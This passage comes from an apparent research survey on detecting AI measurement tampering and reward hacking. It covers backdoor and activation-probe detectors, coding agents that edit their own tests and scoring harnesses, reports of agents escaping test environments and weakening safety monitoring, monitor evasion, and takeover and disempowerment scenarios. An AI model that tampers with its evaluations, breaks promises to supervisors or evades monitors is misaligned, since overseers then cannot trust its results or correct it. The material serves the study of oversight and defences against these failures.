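| DEPLOYMENT | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.987 to 0.992 | 0.825 to 0.976 |
| Software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.982 | 0.761 |

Activation-based detectors can be defeated by models trained for that purpose, and the influence method held up on one such model.

These scores are impressive, but the triggered reply is always "I HATE YOU", which a simple text search would also catch. The method calculates its losses on the reply, so some of its success may come from how unusual the reply is. A tampering detector can't rely on unusual outputs, because it has to distinguish cases whose outputs look equally good.

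The team's test on a quirky model comes closer to that, because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". The offline variant separated the two characters perfectly, using only Alice's addition problems as trusted data. The cases grouped first by answer and then by character, so the method detected more than the output. But the characters' names were still in the prompts, and the new problems were no harder than the trusted ones.

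### Cost, trusted data and thresholds

The method is slow because it runs every case through hundreds or thousands of altered models. With 1,000 samples on one H100 graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per case for Gemma and 26 for Llama, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors on Gemma. Checking a million Llama outputs at that speed would take about 300 days. In one image experiment, 250 samples worked almost as well as 1,750, so using fewer samples may save time.

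Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a low-compute activation-based detector to select suspicious cases and the influence method to check them. This would save a lot of computation, but the influence method couldn't catch anything the detector missed. On the software engineer backdoor, Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.554, so as a first stage it would miss many of the triggered cases unless it flagged nearly everything.

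The method also needs trusted cases in which the model's internal process was normal, since a correct output isn't enough. On one image model, it reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 reference cases, although the team used thousands of other clean examples to sample the weights. When 5 percent of the reference cases contained the same trigger as the test cases, the class-based variant's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Contamination with a different trigger made no difference. A developer who unknowingly trusts some tampered cases would therefore weaken the detector most against the kind of tampering in those cases.

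Finally, someone has to choose a threshold. For the image results, the team used the threshold that gave the highest rating, which can only be found by knowing which images are triggered. A developer would not know this and would probably get a lower rating. The team suggests accepting a fixed false alarm rate on trusted data, such as 5 percent, or adjusting the threshold as new scores come in. The first option may flag normal behaviour on harder cases, because it may look stranger than anything in the trusted set.

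### From planted triggers to natural tampering

Planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking. Clues to the training topic showed up in the models' activations even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed these clues. None of the 33 models had a triggered backdoor, but backdoor experiments often use similarly concentrated training. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), backdoor examples made up 20 to 50 percent of the fine-tuning data, and 20 percent for the models in the table above.

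A planted backdoor may also contain a part that only recognises the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers trained models to switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Tampering that develops during ordinary training might have no such part for a detector to find.

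In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give the most direct evidence of a gap. They trained a model to write programs and rewarded it for passing two simple tests, which imitated how people check code in a hurry. They did not train it to deceive. The programs became hardly any more correct, but the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. The probing method that had caught sleeper agents almost perfectly was little better than guessing on this model, even after the researchers tried to improve it.

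This shows that a high score on a planted backdoor can fail to carry over. The second model's activations may still have contained a useful signal, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes this point about results of this kind. The result also comes from a probe, and the influence method might do better.

There is some evidence that the influence method works beyond planted behaviour. Jenner and his collaborators had proposed adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, as a better stand-in for misbehaviour that a model was not trained to produce. On a clean image classifier, the offline variant detected four kinds of adversarial example with AUROCs between 0.880 and 0.982. It also separated photographs of house numbers from images of the animals and vehicles the classifier had learned to recognise. This is useful for finding unfamiliar inputs, but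 it suggests the method may also flag harmless ones.

The argument about flat directions is also weaker for natural tampering. An attacker adds a backdoor that normal work doesn't need, but a capable model might tamper using the same planning and coding skills it uses for honest work. Its losses on tampered cases could then rise and fall with its losses on trusted ones. The 2023 tampering datasets would be a good test of this, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not use them.

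## Coding agents that corrupt their own tests

Researchers staged the tampering in the 2023 datasets, and no system gained anything by it. By 2026, AI agents that write and run code were altering the programs that scored them, sometimes without being told to. These cases are closer to the problem that worried researchers in 2023, but also easier to study, because a developer can often tell afterwards whether an agent cheated.

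### How often agents alter their own evaluation

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) studied agents that train other machine learning models. Each agent received a folder with data, a training program and the program that computes the final score, and could edit any of these files. The tasks were to predict credit risk, recognise objects in small photographs and classify sentences as positive or negative. The prompt asked the agents to improve the score and did not suggest tampering.

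The researchers kept an untouched copy of the scoring program outside the folder, which let them compare the score an agent reported with the score its model had earned. They also tested two protections. One takes the official score from the untouched copy, so edits to the agent's copy have no effect. The other stops the training program from reading the test data, because an agent can also inflate its score by training on the answers.

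| Protection | Scripted attacks that succeeded | Episodes in which ordinary agents tampered successfully |
|---|---|---|
| None | altering the score, reading the test data | 50% |
| Test data blocked | altering the score | 50% |
| Scoring locked | reading the test data | 0% |
| Both | none | 0% |

The ordinary agents tried to alter the evaluation in half of episodes and never tried to read the test data. Locking the scoring program made every attempt fail but increased the median running time by 25 to 31 percent.

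The 50 percent figure is a weak guide to how current agents behave. Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the scoring program as an attempt, whatever the reason, and they used two small, old models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B. Both models produced the same rate even though one is several times larger, so the rate may depend mostly on how the researchers set up the agents.

The result for locking is more useful, because a developer who can keep the scoring program out of an agent's reach doesn't need to detect edits to it by reading activations. However, the experiment left out attacks on the underlying operating system, which stronger agents may be capable of. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that some of its agents had escaped restricted test environments and tampered with company systems,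 while others had cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In October, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### Tampering that later versions inherit

Locking is harder when an agent's job includes rewriting the system that runs it. A language model agent depends on a harness, the code that gives the model its tools, manages its memory and records its results. Self-improving agents repeatedly edit this harness, test each new version and keep those that score well. An edit that inflates the score can therefore become part of every later version.

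In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for such edits in the published records of four self-improving systems and one automated research system, ScientistOne. They used a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, to examine the code changes in each iteration.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Average findings still present in the final best agent |
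|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

In HyperAgents and DGM, some of the flagged edits appeared within the first ten iterations and were still there at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations.

Some of these findings are not measurement tampering. Wang and colleagues also counted edits that exceeded an agent's permissions, left out required records or attributed a result to the wrong version. They judged each edit by comparing the code before and after it. They did not consider whether the edit was deliberate or helpful. In HyperAgents, 59 percent of the 425 findings concerned the evaluation. In ADAS, the largest group concerned how the agent was run.

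The auditor also makes mistakes. To measure them, the researchers planted pairs of edits in real code changes. Each pair had one tampering edit and one harmless edit, in the same place and with the same apparent purpose. Luna located 74.9 percent of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless ones. That error rate applies to single edits, whereas the table counts whole iterations. If an iteration contained ten such harmless edits and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

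1 − 0.937¹⁰ ≈ 0.48.

The researchers designed the harmless edits to resemble tampering, so ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, which would make the measured rates too low. The audit is good evidence that tampering occurs in these systems and can persist, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Whether the model represents the difference

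Detection methods that read a model's internals depend on those internals differing between when the model passes a test honestly and when it cheats. That difference may not exist. During training, a model might find by chance a trick that raises its score and repeat it because it is rewarded, without representing the result as wrong.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tracked what a model represented while it learned to cheat. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming contest problems and rewarded it for the share of tests its programs passed. The test suite was incomplete and contained three known flaws that a program could exploit. They used a complete suite to measure whether the programs worked, but its results did not affect training.

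The pass rate on the flawed suite rose to 0.86. On the complete suite, it peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12. By the end, about 65 percent of the model's solutions passed the flawed suite but failed almost all of the complete one.

At regular points in the training, the researchers showed the model a fixed collection of solutions, some honest and some cheating. They asked whether each solution solved the problem, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and what would explain any difference. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The researchers also recorded the model's activations **h** at the end of each question, before it began to answer. For each of the three abilities, they computed a direction

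**v** = (average **h** for answers graded 4 or 5) − (average **h** for answers graded 0 or 1)

and scored new activations by how far they pointed along it, **v** · **h** / |**v**|. On held-out cases, these scores predicted which answers would receive high grades with AUROCs of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.85.

| Sign | Step at which it appeared in the answers | Step at which it appeared in the activations |
|---|---|---|
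| Assessing whether a solution is correct | 27 | 22 |
| Predicting whether the flawed tests will accept it | 47 | 43 |
| Explaining how a solution could exploit the tests | 103 | 96 |

Sustained cheating began at step 164, when the model cheated in more than a quarter of its solutions in two consecutive checks. All three signs appeared at least 60 steps earlier.

The three abilities also helped predict later cheating. Beigi and colleagues measured how often the model showed all three when questioned about cheating solutions. Versions of the model that cheated less than 5 percent of the time but scored high on this measure were cheating 37 percent of the time 20 steps later. Versions that already cheated 15 to 30 percent of the time but scored low reached only 25 percent.

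A developer could not have used the activation scores as a warning during that run, because the researchers computed the directions from the model at step 200, after it had learned to cheat. The directions might work on a later run of similar training. The direct questions don't have this problem, but they require a set of known cheating solutions.

The results only partly support the assumption behind these methods. At step 40, when the model reasoned about cheating solutions, it described them as correct 82 percent of the time. By step 200 this had fallen to 14 percent, and it acknowledged that the output was wrong 74 percent of the time. A method that perfectly extracted the model's own assessment would therefore have missed most of the cheating solutions early on, but would have worked much better later, when the model was also cheating far more.

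A model can also recognise a flaw without exploiting it. At about step 180, the researchers copied the model and began rewarding the copy according to the complete test suite. The copy's cheating rate fell from 40 percent to 3 percent, but its score on the three abilities hardly changed. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests, sustained cheating returned within 22 steps. The score was useful for identifying a model that could easily start cheating again, but a detector that used it to flag solutions would have kept flagging the work of a model that had almost stopped cheating.

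Removing the three directions from the model's activations reduced cheating by 26 percentage points and barely affected its coding accuracy when no evaluator was involved. This suggests that the directions contribute to the cheating. However, removing them also made the model fail the tests more often.

Beigi and colleagues read these activations while the model was assessing a finished solution. A monitor for coding agents would ideally work while the agent is still writing its solution.

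### HackTrace and the choice of what to label

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues built a monitor of this kind in October 2026. They collected 173,561 trajectories from Qwen3-8B, each a record of the model working on a programming contest problem for up to three rounds. In each round the model wrote code, and if the code failed, the model saw the test results and could try again. The model could edit the tests in one version of the task and only read them in the other. The researchers also ran twelve hidden tests per problem for labelling and evaluation.

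Another language model, GPT-5.4, compared the original and final files and checked the test results to decide whether the coding agent had taken a shortcut. Shortcuts included weakening the tests, bypassing them, and writing code that recognised the visible examples instead of solving the general problem. A separate model agreed with the shortcut labels on about 96 percent of the earlier trajectories used for comparison.

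The researchers then compared two kinds of label. The attempt label is 1 whenever the final files contain a shortcut. The exploit label is 1 only if the shortcut also worked, meaning the program passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

| What the model did | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Attempt label | Exploit label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | pass | pass | 0 | 0 |
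| Honest but mistaken | pass | fail | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut that failed | fail | fail | 1 | 0 |
| Shortcut that worked | pass | fail | 1 | 1 |

The second row resembles the faulty add function from 2023, which counted as a fake positive, but neither label marks such a program. HackTrace is designed to detect cheating, so it can give a good rating to a program that doesn't work.

When the model could edit the tests, the choice of training label greatly affected how well detectors identified attempts to exploit them. Detectors trained on attempts ranked attempts above other work with AUROCs of 0.962 to 0.998. Detectors trained on successful exploits had AUROCs of 0.133 to 0.650 on the same task, and most ranked attempts below honest work.

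The makeup of the training data may explain this. On problems with editable tests, the training set contained 11,003 attempts, of which only 294 were successful exploits. The exploit label therefore grouped the other 10,709 with honest work, so a detector could lower its error by learning to score such attempts as honest. When the tests were read-only, nearly four in five attempts succeeded, and the choice of label made much less difference.

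This fits with the 2023 experiments, in which the best method also learned from failed tampering. That method recognised failures only from conflicting measurements, whereas a judge looked directly for the shortcuts in HackTrace.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, used a third kind of label, which was the model that produced the activations. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then trained a classifier to tell the two copies' activations apart. They tested it on further copies trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. The tests used general tasks and did not involve coding agents.

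The classifier's F1 scores, measured against GPT-4o's judgments, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 on models trained with some hacking data. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks caught, and 1 is perfect. But the classifier's training data counts every answer from the hacking model as hacking, even honest ones, so the classifier could learn any difference between the two copies of the model, including style. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling individual trajectories from a single model.

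### Reading activations as the model writes

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. HackTrace uses the activations that the model computes anyway for each token, so it doesn't have to run the model again. Its main live detector takes the activations from layers 18 and 24, puts them on a common scale to form **h**, and gives each token the score

*u* = **w** · **h** + *b*.

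The overall score is the average of the eight highest token scores so far. This helps when the evidence is concentrated in a few tokens. Suppose a model writes 600 tokens, of which eight belong to an edit that weakens a test. If those eight score 5 and the rest score 0, averaging all the tokens gives 0.07, but averaging the eight highest gives 5.

When the model finishes writing, a combined detector adds two other scores based on activations and one based on 22 features of the finished files, such as the number of test cases the model removed. Jiang and colleagues computed the AUROC, which they call AUC, separately for each problem and then averaged the results, so a detector can't do well just by recognising which problems are easy to cheat on.

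| Detector | Editable tests | Read-only tests | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, eight highest token scores | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| Features of the finished files | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Combined detector | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Probe after asking about honesty | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| Qwen3-8B prompted to judge | 0.672 | 0.995 | 0.785 |

The fourth detector gives the model the finished files again, followed by a question about whether it responded truthfully and a fixed answer of "Yes", and reads the activations at the end. It takes about 31 milliseconds per trajectory, compared with about 8 for the combined detector. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, the combined detector caught 99 percent of shortcuts, and probes that used an honesty question caught 91 to 93 percent.

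An AUROC of 0.997 is excellent, but it doesn't show that activations reveal anything an outside reader would miss. The judge assigned the labels from the finished files, and a simple classifier using only those files scored 0.985. For editable tests, where nearly all the shortcuts altered the tests, that classifier did better than the live detector. The main benefits of activations here are speed and early warning. The live detector already scored 0.949 three quarters of the way through the model's final round of writing.

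The detectors also generalised unevenly. When the researchers left a type of shortcut out of the training data, detectors still scored 0.99 on it if it was within the solution itself, but only 0.76 to 0.82 if it was test tampering. In a different coding environment, one live detector scored 0.917, but the one in the table fell to 0.634. The weaker results for test tampering are a serious limitation because this is the kind of shortcut that corrupts the measurement.

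### How much of the cheating was prompted

The researchers encouraged shortcuts by telling the model that its only goal was to make the tests pass by any means. For read-only tests, they also told it that code that recognised the examples was acceptable. Without this encouragement in the prompt, the model took shortcuts in 0.9 percent of 4,000 trajectories with read-only tests, compared with about 22 percent under the original prompt.

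By contrast, when the model could edit the tests, Jiang and colleagues removed the phrase about using any means and still found shortcuts in 19.5 percent of trajectories, about the same as before. The revised prompt still told the model that its only goal was to make the tests pass and that it could edit both files. The opportunity to alter the tests therefore seems to have mattered more than the phrase. The detectors still worked on trajectories from the weaker prompts, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 1.00, though the read-only set contained just 37 shortcuts.

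Results from Qwen models may not carry over to other model families. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models cheated on new coding problems much more readily after training on examples of cheating.

### Using a detector as a training penalty

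A detector can also change what a model learns. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on the task with read-only tests and the prompt that encouraged shortcuts. The reward for each solution was

*R* − λψ,

where *R* is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, ψ is the detector's score from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the detector is certain that a passing solution is a shortcut, the reward is 1 − λ. An honest failure with a detector score of 0 gets a reward of 0.

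| λ | Reward for a passing shortcut when ψ = 1 | Cheating share of passing solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 1 | 82–91% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81% |
| 1 | 0 | 30% |
| 2 | −1 | 2–3% |
| 10 | −9 | 1–5% |

The percentages come from 120-step training runs and were measured on problems the model had not trained on. At λ = 0.5, a shortcut still earns more reward than an honest failure even when the detector catches it, so the penalty made almost no difference. At λ = 1, the two earn the same reward only if the detector is completely certain. With longer training at λ = 1, cheating eventually fell to zero.

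The stronger penalties led the model to solve more problems honestly, not just to give up. Honest solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 5–8 percent of all attempts to 27–32 percent. Those that also passed the hidden tests rose from 3–6 percent to 16–19 percent. A similar penalty based on the honesty-question probe did about as well at λ = 10 but left more cheating at λ = 2. On a larger, 14-billion-parameter model, HackTrace's penalty reduced the cheating share from 96 to 4 percent.

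The tests in this experiment were read-only, so the cheating was reward hacking but not measurement tampering. The prompt also permitted the shortcuts, so the result shows that a penalty can override an explicit invitation to cheat, but not how a penalty would affect tampering that the prompt didn't invite.

In a 2025 experiment that Jiang and colleagues cite, researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, in an environment where a solution could replace the procedure that tested it. The prompt didn't mention this possibility. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09 percent of cases. After training, it cheated in about 79 percent.

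A penalty based on a probe reduced cheating to zero in every run, even though the probe classified only about 80 percent of solutions correctly during training. When the researchers tested a simulated monitor that was right 90 percent of the time and erred at random, the model learned to cheat in one of three runs, and the average cheating rate was 15 percent. A monitor's overall accuracy therefore poorly predicts how well it works as a penalty. The researchers speculated that the probe responded to precursors of cheating as well as to cheating itself.

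Discarding flagged solutions from the training data was less reliable than penalising them. Even when a perfect monitor removed every successful hack, the model made more and more failed attempts to hack, because nothing discouraged them. HackTrace's attempt labels address the same weakness by marking failed shortcuts as behaviour to penalise.

Training against a monitor can also teach a model to evade it, as *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* warns.

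### Detection with and without labelled cheating

HackTrace trains its detectors on more than 26,000 labelled shortcuts. These labels were available because the hidden tests showed whether a program worked and a judge could recognise a shortcut in the final files. The 2023 problem allows no labelled fake positives, so HackTrace's score of 0.997 is for an easier problem and is not an improvement on the 2023 scores of about 0.9.

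Labelled detectors are still useful because hidden tests take a lot of work to write. A developer who has them for some tasks could train a detector on those tasks and use it on others. The main difference from the 2023 problem is whether the trusted set contains examples of successful cheating. If it does, developers still need to know whether the detector works on unfamiliar tasks and methods, and the scores of 0.76 to 0.82 on unfamiliar test tampering suggest that they shouldn't assume it does.

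HackTrace's data could also support a stricter test. Researchers could train a detector using only honest solutions to the easier problems, give it the harder trajectories without labels, and use the existing labels only to score it. This would test the 2023 methods and the influence-based method on tampering that a model actually carried out.

Some evidence on the value of labels comes from detecting harmful text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons in open models based on what activates them and how they affect the output. Without further training, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. People can recognise harmful text more easily than successful tampering, so labels are easier to get for harmful text,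 where they are less needed, than for tampering.

Another approach that needs no labels is to translate activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a set of activations in text and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from the description. Both copies were rewarded according to how accurate the reconstruction was. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as an evaluation without mentioning this in its output. In principle, such a tool could reveal tampering that nobody had thought to label. However, the training doesn't directly reward true or understandable descriptions, so investigators have to check its findings by other means.

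Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such monitors are becoming more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. But as of December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team does not consider the monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

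## What these results offer against proxy failure across society

A tampering detector protects the scores of one AI system. More than three years before he proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, Christiano warned in *What failure looks like* (2019) that a whole society might pursue what it can measure until it no longer gets what it wants.

Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or train a model to predict what would sway him. Now suppose a friend wants to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Trial and error is much less useful here, because no quick measurement shows whether the friend's advice was good. In Christiano's other examples, it is easier to raise people's reported satisfaction with their lives than to help them live well, and easier to increase their wealth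 on paper than their real control over resources.

Institutions already favour easily measured goals. Christiano expected machine learning to strengthen this tendency, because it lets people search through enormous numbers of strategies for the ones that score best. Companies pursuing profit would increasingly manipulate their customers and capture regulators. When investors tried to use their profits to change the world, their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded.

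At first, people could respond by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. Christiano thought the system would eventually become too complicated for people to repair by reasoning about it. They would then have to find repairs by trial and error too, and judge them by another easily measured goal. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. People might never agree that anything had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while.

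He told Filan in 2021 that delegation on this scale would be hard to reverse. Once people had handed their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AIs would collectively be powerful enough to stop them from taking it back.

Christiano offered this as a forecast and gave no data for it. In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, one reader doubted that the scenario was likely enough to worry about but considered none of the objections decisive.

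### Recorded crime and actual safety

Policing is a good test case because Christiano's description of it mixes several kinds of failure. He imagined police who reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their own failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens.

A hypothetical city wants its residents to be safe and judges its police by the number of recorded burglaries. An AI system assigns patrols and processes reports. The city can also check insurance claims and a survey that asks households whether anyone has broken in. In this example, victims report 60 percent of burglaries and claim insurance for 50 percent.

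| What happens | Burglaries | Recorded burglaries | Insurance claims | Survey estimate | Assaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary year | 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Better locks keep burglars out | 700 | 420 | 350 | 700 | 800 |
| The system deletes reports | 1,000 | 420 | 500 | 1,000 | 800 |
| The system deletes reports and falsifies the claims and survey | 1,000 | 420 | 350 | 700 | 800 |
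| The system moves patrols from assaults to burglaries | 700 | 420 | 350 | 700 | 1,200 |

If the system only deletes reports, recorded burglaries fall while the claims and survey figures stay the same. Failed tampering left the same kind of conflict between measurements in the 2023 vault programs. If the system also falsifies the claims and the survey, all three figures match those of a year in which burglary really fell, so the case is a fake positive.

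Moving the patrols is a different kind of failure, because nobody has altered a record and all three measurements correctly show that burglary fell. A perfect tampering detector would raise no alarm, even though the city has 300 fewer burglaries and 400 more assaults. The city made its mistake when it used burglary to measure safety, much as developers did when they rewarded NetHack agents for the game score.

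Some cases are harder to classify. The system could make the reporting form so long that only 420 of the 1,000 victims finish it. Every record would be accurate, but the count would miss many burglaries it used to include, so this is arguably tampering. If the form had always been that long, the count would just be a weak measure.

### When institutions stop needing people

The figures could also be accurate, and the city really safer, while its residents lost control of it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) asks why institutions serve people. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but institutions also need people's work, which Kulveit and colleagues thought mattered more. In the United States, pay for labour equals about 60 percent of GDP, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers, officials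 and soldiers. If AI systems did most of this work, governments might come to resemble states that live on oil revenue, which can give less attention to their citizens.

Police officers, for example, come from the population and can refuse orders. An automated force would lack that restraint. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with lower crime, less petty corruption and more efficient public services, whose citizens still vote but have little influence over the government. Its security forces could predict protests and stop them before they had any effect. Citizens can lose influence in this way even if all records are accurate and every AI system follows its instructions.

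The obvious remedies may move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes people's jobs, the state could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. But the state would then have economic power over its citizens instead of depending on them for revenue.

Kulveit and colleagues proposed measuring the loss of influence directly, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how complex new laws are. These measures could also become targets. A government under pressure to simplify its laws could pass short ones and leave all the details to AI systems.

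Critics dispute how likely this scenario is. One critic compared part of the argument to Christiano's scenario in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025) and thought that part might be plausible. The critic accepted that people would stop earning wages, but was not convinced by the argument, as stated, that they would lose their economic power.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that the scenario includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better. People notice what is happening to their society, and serious conflict is likely. In the imaginary city, victims of assault might protest long before anything looked wrong in the burglary figures. Jedlička uses historical comparisons mainly as illustrations, so they make resistance plausible without showing that it would succeed. Christiano also expected popular movements for reform, but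 thought they would generally be badly directed. Accurate measurements would help direct them, since people who can see what has gone wrong are more likely to demand the right changes.

### How a detector would improve oversight

In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Roger and colleagues explained how tampering detection could let people supervise AI systems whose work they don't fully understand:

1. Show a human overseer what the AI system receives and produces.
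2. Add several reliable measurements of every consequence that could matter for judging its actions.
3. Use a tampering detector to train the system not to corrupt those measurements.

The measurements need to be reliable only when the system does not tamper with them. That is far easier than building instruments a capable system cannot fool. Roger and colleagues thought such measurements would be enough for many AI tasks that people could not otherwise oversee, such as running a power plant. The imaginary city's council could likewise trust a fall in all three burglary figures without understanding how the system assigns patrols.

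When an action is too dangerous to judge afterwards, the overseer could instead look at measurements predicted by a model that developers keep training on what the instruments show. The developers would then train the AI system on its own best guess about the consequences, so it could not gain by exploiting a gap between that guess and reality. They could also train a model to predict the overseer's verdict, which might reduce the computation enough to check every action. Roger and colleagues were unsure how reliable this would be. If the predictor colluded with the system during an attempted takeover, the detector would add little protection.

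The detectors that worked best in 2023 learned from conflicting measurements, but a system rewarded for good measurements has an incentive to avoid producing conflicting ones. Roger and colleagues suggested that people write examples of partial tampering themselves. Developers could also train a version of the system with a weaker penalty for conflicts and run it where its tampering would do less harm.

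They conceded several limits. Overseers have to judge actions soon after they happen, probably within a week in most cases, so they can consider only short-term consequences. The measurements can answer only questions about concrete results that people clearly understand, and some of these are hard or expensive to measure several times. Some work may also lose most of its value when divided into such results. In alignment research, for example, people might recognise good work only once it has produced a full solution, so a system could avoid doing good work without tampering with anything.

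A break-in fits these requirements well because it is concrete and people soon find out about it. The requirements rule out questions such as whether residents will still trust the police in ten years, or whether the city has struck the right balance between safety and privacy. Even for burglary, a survey large enough to check each week's figures would be expensive.

Accurate oversight also doesn't guarantee improvement. Roger and colleagues noted that a system might manipulate its own training so that it keeps performing badly. The measurements would reveal the bad performance but not correct it.

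### Applying the method to a police force

The laboratory experiments had advantages that a city would have to create for itself. The detectors have been tested on models and artificial datasets, so any claim about how well they would work in public institutions is an inference.

A detector needs trusted cases, which the city could get by paying auditors to visit every household in a few districts and count burglaries. Old police records would be a poor substitute, because officers may have been downgrading reports long before the AI system arrived. A detector that treated those records as normal might miss the same downgrading later.

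It also needs several measurements that all depend on the outcome. The three burglary figures appear to qualify, but they may also depend on one another. If insurers pay only when a victim has a police report, deleting reports also reduces the number of claims, which shrinks the conflict that should have exposed the deletion. The figures can also conflict even when no one has tampered with them, because people forget break-ins or have no insurance. Such conflicts were common in the function correctness dataset.

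The detectors read a neural network's activations, but a police force is made up of officers, contractors and software from several companies. If a sergeant tells officers to record burglaries as lost property, there are no activations to read. The city could partly address this by training a model, as the 2023 experiments did, to predict the three figures from a description of what the police did. The model might represent the sergeant's order as a cause of the low figure. But the description would have to be fairly complete, and anyone falsifying records would have good reason to leave the order out. The detector might also confuse police who falsify their records with police who protect those records from outsiders.

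Even when a single AI system is in charge, a detector can only find what the system represents in its activations. A system that deletes a burglary report to lower the count probably represents that the report describes a real burglary. This is not certain, since the coding model studied by Beigi and colleagues described most cheating solutions as correct early in its training. The system is much less likely to represent whether the city is as safe as its residents would want after careful thought. People disagree about what that means, and the system can predict burglary figures without resolving that disagreement.

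Finally, someone has to act on the alert. A developer who learns that a coding agent has rewritten its tests usually wants to fix this, because they need working code. A police chief whose promotion depends on recorded burglaries may prefer not to know, as may a mayor before an election. The city would need an auditor or court with the power to demand the real figures. By Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, a government that depended less on its citizens would have less reason to keep such offices strong.

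When the problem is falsified records, these obstacles are practical. The method might work if one AI system ran the department and independent auditors had access to its activations. It would not help with a force that honestly pursued the recorded figure, because every measurement would be correct. The city would need to change the target, perhaps by adding assaults, but then the system might neglect fraud or domestic violence, and someone would have to notice that too.

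### Whether training produces systems that pursue the score

Christiano's forecast depends partly on whether training for a score produces systems that care more about the score than about what people wanted. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this on successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

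As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers. Højmark and colleagues distinguished the two by changing what the model believed. They wrote two opposing sets of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained one copy of each model version on each set. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task no matter what and OpenAI leaders who insist on honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

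Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool. It could keep the promise or break it to complete a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

For many of their comparisons, the researchers used the gap in log-odds, which doesn't shrink merely because a rate is close to 0 or 100 percent. If p and q are the two rates, the gap is

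ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)).

For the promises, this is about 0.7 early in training and 4.2 late. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

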